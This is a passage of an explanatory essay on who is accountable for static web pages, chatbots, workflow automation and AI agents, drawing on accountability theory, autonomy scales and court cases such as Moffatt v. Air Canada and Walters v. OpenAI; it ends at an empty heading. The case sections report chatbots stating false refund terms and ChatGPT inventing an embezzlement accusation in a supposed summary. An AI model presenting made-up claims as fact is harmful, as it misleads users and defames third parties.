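# Who is accountable for what an automated system does: static web pages, chatbots, workflow automation and AI agents compared

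## What does it mean to be accountable for a system, and how do the four kinds differ?

Organisations use automated systems to give people information and carry out tasks for them. A shop's website sets out its refund policy, a bank's chatbot answers questions about fees, a payroll program pays wages on the last working day of the month, and an AI agent with access to someone's inbox and calendar books a trip. Nobody watches each of these systems as it works. When one of them misinforms a customer or sends money to the wrong place, somebody has to explain what happened and put it right. That responsibility could fall to whoever wrote the content, built the software, trained the language model inside it (a program that has learned to generate text from large amounts of existing text), or decided to use the system.

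One simple answer is that the people who configure a system remain accountable for what it does. Configuration here means everything people settle before the system runs: its content, rules, goal, instructions, tools, permissions, triggers, limits and defaults. This answer seems almost obviously right for a web page. It needs an argument for an agent that takes steps nobody listed in advance, and that argument depends on what "accountable" means and on how much each kind of system leaves undecided until it runs.

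### Four senses of "responsible"

People use the word "responsible" for at least four different relations between a person and an outcome, and they often switch from one to another when they argue about automated systems.

Of the four kinds, causal responsibility requires the least. It means only that something a person did led to the outcome. *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), notes that "responsibility" can refer to this causal link alone. A driver whose van skids on ice and knocks down a garden wall caused the damage, even if she drove perfectly well.

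If someone is morally responsible for an outcome, it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, substantially revised in 2023) gives three conditions that most accounts share: the person had a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, could have known what might follow, and was free to choose what to do. A driver who causes a crash while reading messages at the wheel meets all three, and most people would blame her.

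Accountability is a relation between people. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007), a study of public institutions in Europe, calls the parties the actor and the forum. The actor must explain to the forum what it did and why. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a boss, can question and judge the actor, who may face consequences as a result. For example, a head teacher is accountable to the school's governors when she has to explain to them why a trip went over budget. The governors can question her and may decline to renew her contract, and she has to answer to them even if a colleague booked the coaches.

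Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty. It can arise without blame. For example, where product liability is strict, a manufacturer must pay for a burn caused by its faulty kettle even if the company took all reasonable care in making it.

Bovens's definition is fairly demanding, and some of what companies call accountability doesn't meet it. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences or whether reporting, explaining and debating are enough. Bovens requires them, because without them the actor is only handing over information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. For the same reason, he doesn't count transparency as accountability. A company that posts an incident report on its website is transparent, but it is accountable only when a particular forum can question the report and act on the answers.

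He also distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes orders, rules and incentives that direct conduct in advance, whereas accountability, as he defines it, concerns conduct after the fact. Configuring a system is control, because it happens beforehand and doesn't involve explaining anything to anyone. The claim about the people who configure a system therefore joins a power they used before it ran to an explanation they owe afterwards. Something has to connect the two, usually a record.

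The OECD uses the word more broadly, to include the expectation that organisations will keep a system working properly throughout its life and show that they have done so, for instance by documenting key decisions. That duty is sensible, but unlike Bovens's definition, it doesn't establish who has to explain a particular failure.

Even then, "the actor" may be hard to identify. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that an outsider struggles to work out who did what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, its head, all its members, or each individual according to what he or she actually did. Holding the organisation to account spares the forum from sorting out individual contributions. Bovens considers individual judgement far more adequate morally, but it requires knowledge of those contributions, which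 outsiders tend to lack.

The software itself is a poor candidate for the actor. It can produce a log, or even an apology, but it has no job, money or reputation to lose, so the last part of the definition does not apply to it.

### The people behind a system

Five roles recur in everything that follows:

- The developer trains the underlying model.
- The system provider builds a product on that model.
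- The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to work for its own purposes.
- The user gives the system a request or a task.
- The affected person is anyone whom the system harms, whether or not that person ever used it.

The list simplifies the one in IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator. The original list also includes suppliers of tools and of platforms for building agents.

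One company may fill several roles. A firm that trains a model and sells a chat application built on it is both developer and system provider, and a retailer that builds its own agent in-house is both system provider and deployer. This overlap helps outsiders because they have fewer companies to contact. But the roles often belong to different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which relied on just three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Many companies that sell an agent therefore depend on a model that another company trained.

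A static web page needs no model, so it has no developer in this sense. Its publisher is the deployer.

### Four kinds of system

A static web page shows every visitor the words its publisher put there. A chatbot answers messages but takes no other action. Workflow automation carries out predetermined steps when a set condition is met. An AI agent uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools, which are functions such as searching a database, sending an email or issuing a payment.

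Only the last of these definitions is contentious. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the field and found no widely accepted meaning of "AI agent". They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (an LLM is a large language model). A payroll program with no AI in it arguably meets OpenAI's definition, since it completes a task without help, but it clearly fails Anthropic's because no LLM directs the process.

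The narrower wording is more useful for questions of accountability because it picks out the systems whose steps people did not specify. Staufer and colleagues apply a similar test for inclusion in their index. A product had to be able to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, accept a task stated in general terms without step-by-step instructions, choose among tools, and have write access to a computer, meaning that it can change things there as well as read them. They caution that words like "choose" are shorthand for computational processes and do not imply human-like intention.

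| | Static web page | Chatbot | Workflow automation | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people fix before it runs | Every word | The model, its instructions and any documents it draws on, but not the wording of each answer | The trigger, every step and every limit | The goal, instructions, tools, permissions and limits, but not the order of steps |
| What starts it | A visitor opens the page | A person sends a message | A set condition holds, such as the arrival of a completed form | A person assigns a task, or a schedule or event sets it off |
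| Who or what chooses the steps | The publisher, and the only step is to display the text | The model composes the answer, and no further step follows | The people who built the workflow | The model, within the reach of its tools |
| What it can change in the world | Nothing directly, only what readers believe and then do | Nothing directly, only what the person in the conversation believes and then does | Whatever its fixed steps touch, such as a bank balance | Whatever its tools and permissions reach |

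### Autonomy as a design decision

A deployed system's autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human intervention between instruction and outcome. The word has a different meaning in moral philosophy where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an autonomous person acts on her own authentic thoughts and motives and can control her behaviour. An AI agent may be highly autonomous in the engineering sense without being something anyone could sensibly blame.

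It is tempting to assume that autonomy simply arrives with better models. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argue that it is a design decision, separate from capability. To show this they hold one imaginary agent constant. It has the same model, the same tools (browsing, running code, writing documents) and the same computer throughout, and it always gets the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They then vary the role of the user, which gives five levels:

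1. Operator: the user plans and drives the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report when the user clicks a button.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent leads, and comes back to the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take the work over directly.
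4. Approver: the user specifies beforehand which actions need a sign-off, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent involves the user only for those or when it gets stuck.
5. Observer: the agent carries on to a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Scales like this are much older than language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later, related scale.

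The scale matters for accountability because somebody chooses the level. A company that lets its agent send payments without sign-off has decided that no person will check a payment before it goes out, and a forum can ask the company why. This choice can affect accountability even when it barely changes the risk. Feng and colleagues judge an agent that earns money entirely alone to be about as risky as one that needs a simple approval to do the same. The two differ more in accountability, because the second requires an identifiable person to approve the action. How much the approval adds to accountability depends on whether that person reads what they approve, and the essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at the approver level.

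Feng and colleagues accept that an agent's capability influences its autonomy, and few people would leave an incapable agent to run unattended for an hour. There is some evidence, though, that autonomy in use doesn't simply follow the release of better models. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and the growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic reasons that if capability alone set the pace, each new model should have produced a jump. It suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the figures describe the extreme tail of one company's product, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

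### Where the ordering breaks down

Whether a chatbot ranks above or below a workflow depends on whether we rank systems by what they leave to a model or by what they can change. A chatbot leaves more to a model because it composes each answer afresh, whereas a workflow chooses nothing. But a workflow can change more because it takes actions and a chatbot doesn't. How much people leave open when they switch a system on therefore doesn't rise steadily from web page to chatbot to workflow to agent.

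Feng and colleagues encounter the same difficulty among agents, so they separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention, in a loose sense, and carry it out. In practice, much of an agent's agency depends on its tools. A single scale cannot measure both autonomy and agency, because an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency, while one that has a wide range of tools but constantly stops for feedback has high agency but low autonomy.

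Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for example by running malicious code, whereas agents can cause harm directly. With a chatbot, a person usually has to decide to act on the answer before any harm occurs, and sometimes that person is the one harmed. A workflow can also cause harm directly, because it can send a payment without anyone reviewing it first.

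Real products also mix the kinds. Of the 30 products in the index, 12 are chat applications with tools attached, 5 are agents that operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are business platforms, typically workflow builders that hand some steps to a model. A single customer-service product might contain fixed help text, a conversational front end, a hard-coded payment check and a model that decides which cases to escalate. Asking who is accountable for "the chatbot" in such a product is likely to mislead, because different people decided how different parts of it work. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* makes a related point about agents alone, that their behaviour depends on the model, the harness (the software that runs the model and connects it to everything else), the tools and the surrounding environment together. The four kinds work better as descriptions of a product's parts than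 as labels for whole products.

### A shop with one refund rule

An invented example makes the comparison easier to follow. A shop refunds purchases up to $200 if the customer asks within 30 days. It can put that rule to work in four ways:

- It publishes the rule on a web page.
- It installs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds.
- It sets up a workflow that pays automatically whenever a request meets the rule.
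- It gives an agent the order records, an email account and the power to issue payments, with the instruction to resolve refund requests.

Even a rule this short leaves open whether the 30 days run from the order or the delivery, and whether the $200 includes postage. On the web page, these questions stay unresolved until a customer and the shop disagree. A chatbot will probably give some answer when a customer asks, even if no one at the shop has considered the question. Whoever builds the workflow has to decide, at least implicitly, because the program must count from some date. The agent may decide differently from one case to the next, and then pay out.

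Suppose a refund goes wrong. Whichever form the shop has used, a customer, a manager or a court can ask the same three questions about it:

1. Who chose the words or the act?
2. Who could have changed the outcome beforehand?
3. What record shows this?

The question about choice is who decided what the system said or did. That might be the owner who wrote the policy or the programmer who picked the date field. If a model composed the sentence or selected the payment, there may be no such person.

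Asking who could have changed the outcome brings in more people, including those who made no specific choice but could have capped the payments, corrected the instructions or required a sign-off. The question follows the conditions for moral responsibility, mainly control and knowledge, and it may well have several correct answers. It may also have none. Some philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where it seems fitting to blame someone for a harm although no one meets the conditions for blame.

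Without a record, nobody can check the answers to the other questions. The OECD asks for traceability of the data, processes and decisions in a system's life, so that people can analyse what the system produced and respond to inquiries. A shop that has kept no records can still say that the manager approved the limit in March, or that the software supplier chose the date field, but the customer cannot check whether that is true.

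## Who answers for what a static web page says?

The publisher is usually accountable for what a static web page says. Somebody chose the words, every visitor sees the same ones until a person edits them, and anyone can save a copy. Holding the page itself responsible for a mistake would be odd, although in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* a Canadian tribunal understood the airline to argue roughly that about its chatbot.

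Even for a static web page, though, responsibility has conditions. Courts have held one publisher responsible for her page without considering whether it was wrong, declined to make another pay for statements that misled its readers, and released a seller from a price on its own website.

### Publishing is something a person does

In late 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who helped to prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda, set up web pages on her home computer. She wanted parishioners preparing for confirmation to find the information they needed. The pages also described her and 18 colleagues with mild humour. They gave everyone's job and hobbies and, in several cases, family circumstances and telephone numbers. She also mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time.

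A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor (about €450). It found that she had processed personal data by automatic means without notifying the data protection authority in writing, had processed sensitive data, and had transferred data abroad without permission. She appealed, and the appeal court asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how to interpret the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

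The European Court of Justice ruled mostly against Lindqvist in *Criminal proceedings against Bodil Lindqvist* (2003). It held that naming people on a web page counts as processing their data at least partly by automatic means, because somebody has to load the page onto a server and make it accessible. The directive's exemption for private and family activities didn't cover pages that an indefinite number of people could read, and her charitable and religious purpose made no difference. Her mention of a person's foot injury counted as health data. But the court agreed with her that loading a page onto a server inside the EU was not a transfer of data abroad, even though people elsewhere could open it. Otherwise every such page would involve a transfer to every country with internet access. The court left it to the Swedish courts to balance privacy against her freedom of expression.

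Mrs Lindqvist had to answer for the pages whether or not anything on them was false, because she had published facts about other people to the world at large. The judges also found that automation was involved, but this did not shift responsibility from her to the machinery. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced the directive, but according to a legal commentary, *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist*, the reasoning about private activities carries over.

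### Your own words and other people's

Mrs Lindqvist wrote what she published. Many websites also display text from other people, such as reviews, comments and adverts. Both American and EU law treat the site's owner more leniently for that text.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It doesn't protect people from liability for their own words, and it counts anyone who helped create or develop the content, even in part, as a source of it. Courts have generally applied the protection even when the service knew about a complaint. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

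Under the EU's hosting exemption, a service that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided that it acts quickly to remove or block the content once it finds out. If someone claims damages, the service can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The exemption began in the E-Commerce Directive (2000) and is now in the Digital Services Act (2022).

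Suppose the shop's website carries customer reviews, and one falsely accuses a named sales assistant of theft. In the United States, she would normally have to pursue the reviewer rather than the shop. In the EU, she could report the review to the shop, which would risk losing its protection from liability if it left the accusation up. Neither rule would protect the shop if it had written the accusation itself.

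A saved copy of the page isn't always enough to tell which of these situations applies. For example, it may show a review under a customer's name but not that the shop rewrote half of it.

### When readers rely on a page that misleads them

Gary and Karen Patchett wanted a swimming pool in their garden. In 2006 Mr Patchett found the website of the Swimming Pool and Allied Trades Association (SPATA), a British trade association. According to the site, its installer members were "fully vetted before being admitted to membership", with checks on their finances and work. The site also described a bond and warranty scheme under which customers could be sure of a finished pool "come what may".

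Mr Patchett took the details of three firms from the site and hired one of them, Crown Pools, for £55,815. By that autumn Crown was in serious financial trouble, and it stopped work before finishing the pool. Crown also turned out not to be a full member of SPATA. The couple sued the association for about £44,000, arguing that its statements were inaccurate and that the scheme didn't cover their pool.

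Nobody disputed the facts, including what SPATA had published. The couple still lost *Patchett v Swimming Pool & Allied Trades Association Ltd* (2009), because two of the three Court of Appeal judges held that SPATA owed them no duty of care. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming someone, in this case by publishing inaccurate statements.

English courts are cautious about imposing this duty when the only harm is financial. They ask whether the publisher took on responsibility towards the reader for what it said, whether the loss was foreseeable, whether publisher and reader were in a close enough relationship ("proximity"), and whether a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. Both sides accepted that SPATA could have foreseen the loss, so they argued mainly about proximity and fairness.

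Lord Clarke, who gave the leading judgment, said that an adviser can expect to owe a duty when they know who will rely on the advice and for which transaction. A duty doesn't normally arise when someone puts a statement into general circulation, where strangers may use it for any purpose. He placed SPATA somewhere between these extremes because it had aimed its website at people who were thinking of buying a pool.

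Another paragraph on the same page counted against the Patchetts. It offered an information pack with a checklist of questions to ask a contractor, but Mr Patchett never requested the pack. Out-Law News quotes Lord Clarke's view that this paragraph limited how far SPATA should have expected readers to rely on the website alone. He also found it hard to describe the contact between the two sides as a relationship.

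The case summary *Patchett and Another v Swimming Pool and Allied Trades Association Ltd* adds that the website had not claimed that a member would stay solvent. Lady Justice Smith disagreed with the other two judges. Their approach encourages publishers to add cautious wording. The Society for Computers and Law's note *Web Site Representations and a Duty of Care* (2009) predicted that the ruling would make disclaimers much more important.

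SPATA was not liable, but it was still accountable in Bovens's sense because it had to justify its website to a court that could have made it pay.

### Why wrong information isn't a defective product

A reader who gets hurt following bad advice might hope to sue the publisher under strict product liability, which applies however careful the producer was. The reader would then not have to argue about duties of care.

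In December 2016 a regional edition of the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a health column that, as Courthouse News reports, told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours. A reader who followed the advice was injured and sued. In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the article was not a defective product, so the directive on defective products didn't make the publisher or the printer liable without fault. *No strict liability for injuries* (2021), a commentary on the ruling, adds that the same applied to the column's author.

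The reasoning separates the newspaper from the advice in it. According to the case note *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability Directive* (2023), a "product" under the directive meant a movable object and excluded services. The advice had nothing to do with the printed paper. If the ink had burned readers' fingers, the newspaper itself might well have been defective, but the paper and ink were fine.

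The case was about print, but the same reasoning probably applies to a web page, where the reader doesn't even receive a physical object. *Product Liability for Information products*, an academic comment on the judgment, supports the outcome but not all of the arguments for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software but still excludes information as such.

An injured reader can still sue the publisher under national contract or negligence law, but she will usually have to show that the publisher broke a promise or failed to take care.

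### A price that nobody meant to publish

SPATA and the *Kronen-Zeitung* intended to publish what they did, but in January 2003 Digilandmall, an online computer shop in Singapore, displayed a price that nobody had chosen.

Employees of a related company were practising with a template for changing many prices at once. The template contained a real product number and made-up prices. One trainee, Samuel Teo, uploaded it to a live website instead of the test site, and a program immediately copied the contents to all three websites that sold the product. The listed price of a Hewlett-Packard office printer fell from 3,854 to 66 Singapore dollars, and its description changed to the number 55.

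Nobody at the company noticed the mistake for nearly five days, until a prospective customer asked whether the price was right. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six friends had ordered 1,606 of these, worth $6.2 million, for about $106,000. The company refused to deliver, and the six sued.

In the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), the judge, V K Rajah, compared a web advertisement to a billboard outside a shop. He also rejected Digilandmall's argument that its automatic confirmation emails hadn't committed it to anything, writing, "It was the defendant's computer system. The defendant programmed the software." Singapore's legislation on electronic transactions supported this, since it treated a message from a party's automated system as coming from that party.

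On the face of it, then, the company had agreed to sell. A mistake doesn't usually release a seller, because buyers must be able to rely on what the seller's words reasonably mean. The exception is when the buyer knows that the seller doesn't mean them, and there was strong evidence that these buyers knew. When a friend told one of them in an online chat that the price was probably an error, he replied, "damn don't tell me they realised their error already", and soon afterwards ordered 100 printers. Others had looked up the normal price, which was around US$2,000.

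The six buyers lost, and their appeal in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2005) failed on everything except some legal costs. But the appeal judges narrowed the exception. Rajah had thought it enough that a buyer ought to have realised there was a mistake. The appeal judges held that a contract is void only if the buyer actually knew, which includes deliberately ignoring the obvious. If a buyer merely ought to have known, a court may set the contract aside only if he also behaved improperly, for instance by keeping quiet about a suspicion. The seller's carelessness is relevant to that decision but doesn't automatically rule out relief.

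A customer who had innocently ordered one printer for her own use would have had a much better claim, although none of the other 778 buyers sued. The exception depends on what the buyer knew, so a seller isn't excused simply because no employee chose the price.

The people who could have prevented the mistake are also easy to identify. Somebody put a real product number into a training exercise, and somebody connected the websites so that one upload changed them all. The company had set no limit on how many printers a customer could order, because it wanted more business.

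### The shop's page shows 90 days

Suppose the shop with the 30-day rule mistakenly lists 90 days on its refund page. A customer reads the page, buys a $150 coat, and brings it back after 60 days. The shop refuses to refund her.

Someone typed "90", perhaps an employee who hit the wrong key or a web designer who reused the text of a Christmas promotion. The customer doesn't need to know which. The shop published the page under its own name, so she can complain directly to the shop, which can work out afterwards whether its employee or the designer made the mistake.

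Whoever typed the number, whoever approved the page, and any employee who read it while it was up could have changed the outcome. Correcting the number once would have fixed it for every later visitor. The customer could also have changed the outcome if she had known about the mistake and asked.

She would probably have a good case, though her chances depend on the country's law and on how the shop presents its terms. Ninety days is generous but not absurd, whereas $66 was less than 2% of the printer's proper price. She also bought the coat from the business that published the page, so she may be able to hold the shop to its terms without having to prove a duty of care, which the Patchetts failed to do. Her case would be weaker if the till receipt gave the limit as 30 days and she had told a friend that the website must be wrong.

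A dated copy of the page, either her own screenshot or a copy from a public web archive, shows what the shop was telling customers when she bought the coat. If the shop has since corrected the page and nobody kept a copy, she may struggle to prove that it ever showed 90 days. The copy won't show who typed the number, but the shop may be able to find out from the version history in its publishing software, if the software keeps one.

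## Who answers for what a chatbot says?

Somebody typed the wrong figure of 90 days on the shop's refund page. If the shop's chatbot gives a customer the same wrong answer, nobody may have typed it, approved it or seen it before she did. Courts have still been willing to hold companies to such answers. They differ on what the person complaining has to prove and how much the company's warning to users about mistakes matters.

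### What people decide when nobody writes the answer

Every answer from a scripted chatbot has a human author. The bot matches a visitor's message to a topic, often by keyword or through a menu, and displays text written in advance. It works much like a static web page with a better index. If it gives a wrong answer, somebody either wrote the text wrongly or set up the matching badly.

With a generative bot, a language model composes the replies, so two customers who ask the same question may get different wording, and occasionally different advice. The people who set up the bot still decide a good deal before the first customer arrives:

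- They choose the model.
- They write its instructions, a standing text that the model receives with every conversation. This might set the tone, rule out certain topics and tell the model what to do when it has no answer.
- They choose the documents it draws on. Many business bots search the company's own documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input. This tends to reduce mistakes, but the model can still misread a passage or combine two that have nothing to do with each other.
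- They decide what warnings users see, and where.
- They decide when a human takes over, for example whenever a customer mentions a complaint.

None of these decisions determines exactly what a bot will say, but each makes some mistakes more likely and others less likely. A bot instructed to always give a definite answer will probably make things up more often than a bot instructed to pass unfamiliar questions to staff. So several parties could usually have changed the outcome with a generative bot, even though there may be no one who chose its words.

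### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by filling in a form within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued.

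The chatbot's reply was wrong. Its words "bereavement fares" linked to another page on the site, which explained that the airline didn't accept requests for these fares after the journey. Moffatt booked flights there and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for a partial refund within the week, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

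Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, and mostly won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

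Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though people often quote it as Air Canada's own.

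Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada, because the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees.

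The tribunal member needed only one sentence to find that Air Canada owed a duty of care, the point on which the Patchetts' claim against the swimming pool association had failed. Air Canada was selling flights to the person who asked the question, whereas the association wasn't selling the pool.

It is less clear what the decision means for generative bots. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) calls Air Canada's bot an AI chatbot, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. It may have been scripted, in which case somebody wrote the sentence about the 90 days and Rivers's comparison with a static page is almost literal. If it was generative, he held the airline responsible for a sentence that nobody wrote, without identifying any particular careless decision. He could do this partly because Air Canada presented so little evidence. A company that produced its test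 results and a prominent warning would present a harder case.

### When the answer is about somebody else

Moffatt chose to use the chatbot, but generated text can also harm people who have never used it, as happened to a publisher in Munich.

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear with its search results. A model writes them much as it would write a chatbot's reply, though they respond to a search rather than a message in a conversation. In January 2026, people connected with the publisher searched for its trading name, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to other companies, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers on what to do about it.

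The publisher had no connection to those companies. The first source the overview cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

Its lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information.

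The publisher and a subsidiary then asked Munich Regional Court I for an injunction. On 28 May 2026, the court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026). It is an interim injunction from a court of first instance, and it awards no damages. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is set to appeal, and Security Management quotes a spokesperson calling the decision "not yet final".

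Google's main defence was that it only displayed third parties' information rather than making statements of its own, and so had to act only once somebody notified it of an obvious violation. German courts do treat ordinary search results this way, because a search engine can't investigate every page it lists.

The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement. The overview arranged and evaluated the search results in new words and, more importantly, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability very unusual.

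The court was also concerned about who else the publisher could have sued, because the law firm and the review sites had never made the claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

Google also argued that users could check the overview by following its links, and that they generally know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German law already treats newspaper front pages this way, since many people read only the headline. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

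The publisher didn't have to prove that Google had been careless, because this kind of order doesn't depend on fault. The court didn't examine how Google had trained or tested its model, but it noted that Google could have compared the overview with its sources and hadn't done so even after the complaint.

By the time of the hearing, Google's system was producing different overviews, some of which explicitly distinguished the publisher from the dubious company. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. The court disagreed because, even on Google's own account, nobody could rule out that the algorithms would repeat the old claims. A company that runs a generative system may therefore be unable to promise, as the publisher of a web page can, that a mistake it has corrected won't recur.

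### A reader who didn't believe it

ChatGPT also produced a false accusation against Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation with which both men had ties. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after several more attempts it produced a summary that described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and said he was accused of embezzling its money.

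None of this was in the complaint. Riehl, who was familiar with the lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make things up before, established within an hour and a half that the summary was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of Gwinnett County in Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, any of which would have been enough:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. OpenAI's terms and other notices warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT's own replies had indicated that it couldn't read the document.
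2. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and didn't challenge OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or knew it was likely to be false.
3. Walters admitted that the output had done him no harm. He had never asked OpenAI to correct it either, which Georgia law requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

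Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, because it knew ChatGPT would make false statements. Cason rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care the company took.

According to a commentary by AEI, an American think tank, she also found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the reply to Riehl would probably be false. This will be true of almost any sentence from a generative bot, since no employee sees it before the user does. A rule that depends on what the publisher knew about a particular statement therefore protects the company behind a chatbot far better than it protects a newspaper, where an editor has at least read the article.

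### What a warning can and can't do

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the claims were different. Walters sought damages for a past statement that one reader had seen and disbelieved. The Munich publisher wanted to prevent further false statements to anyone who searched for its name, and under German law it didn't need to show fault. It had also complained to Google, while Walters hadn't complained to OpenAI.

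The warnings also differed. Riehl received several, including general ones and a reply about the specific document he was asking about. The Munich judges found nothing comparable in the overview. Their reasoning leaves open whether a clear warning from Google above the text would have changed the outcome, although they would probably still have objected that readers shouldn't have to disprove an accusation.

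Walters thought warnings shouldn't count for much. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that his lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison is partly fair, since somebody who repeats a rumour with a disclaimer can still ruin a reputation. But Cason's ruling rested on more than the disclaimers, because Riehl had other reasons for doubt and didn't believe what he read.

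A user can read a warning and check the chatbot's answer before acting on it. Walters and the publisher were described in the answers but weren't part of the conversation, so a warning could protect them only if it stopped other people from believing the accusation. Somebody deciding whether to subscribe to a magazine may well go elsewhere instead of doing the hour and a half of research that Riehl did.

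*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, nobody will be able to win one. The post also describes Walters's case as too weak to offer more than limited guidance, which seems right given that he admitted he had suffered no harm. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the assumption that readers are sceptical to become harder to defend as people rely on generative AI for everyday and professional decisions.

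The opposing worry is that strict rules could make these systems too risky to offer. Cason thought Walters's argument would have this effect on language models. Google raised a similar objection in Munich, but the court found that Google hadn't substantiated it. Schneier estimates that AI Overviews could contain 16,000 errors a second, assuming that about 10% are wrong and that Google handles five trillion searches a year. That is probably too high because it assumes every search produces an overview. Schneier accepts that most of the errors do no harm, but he would welcome a ruling that forced Google to make the harmful ones very rare. He mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing in Ontario after a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

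### How English law might treat a chatbot's false statement

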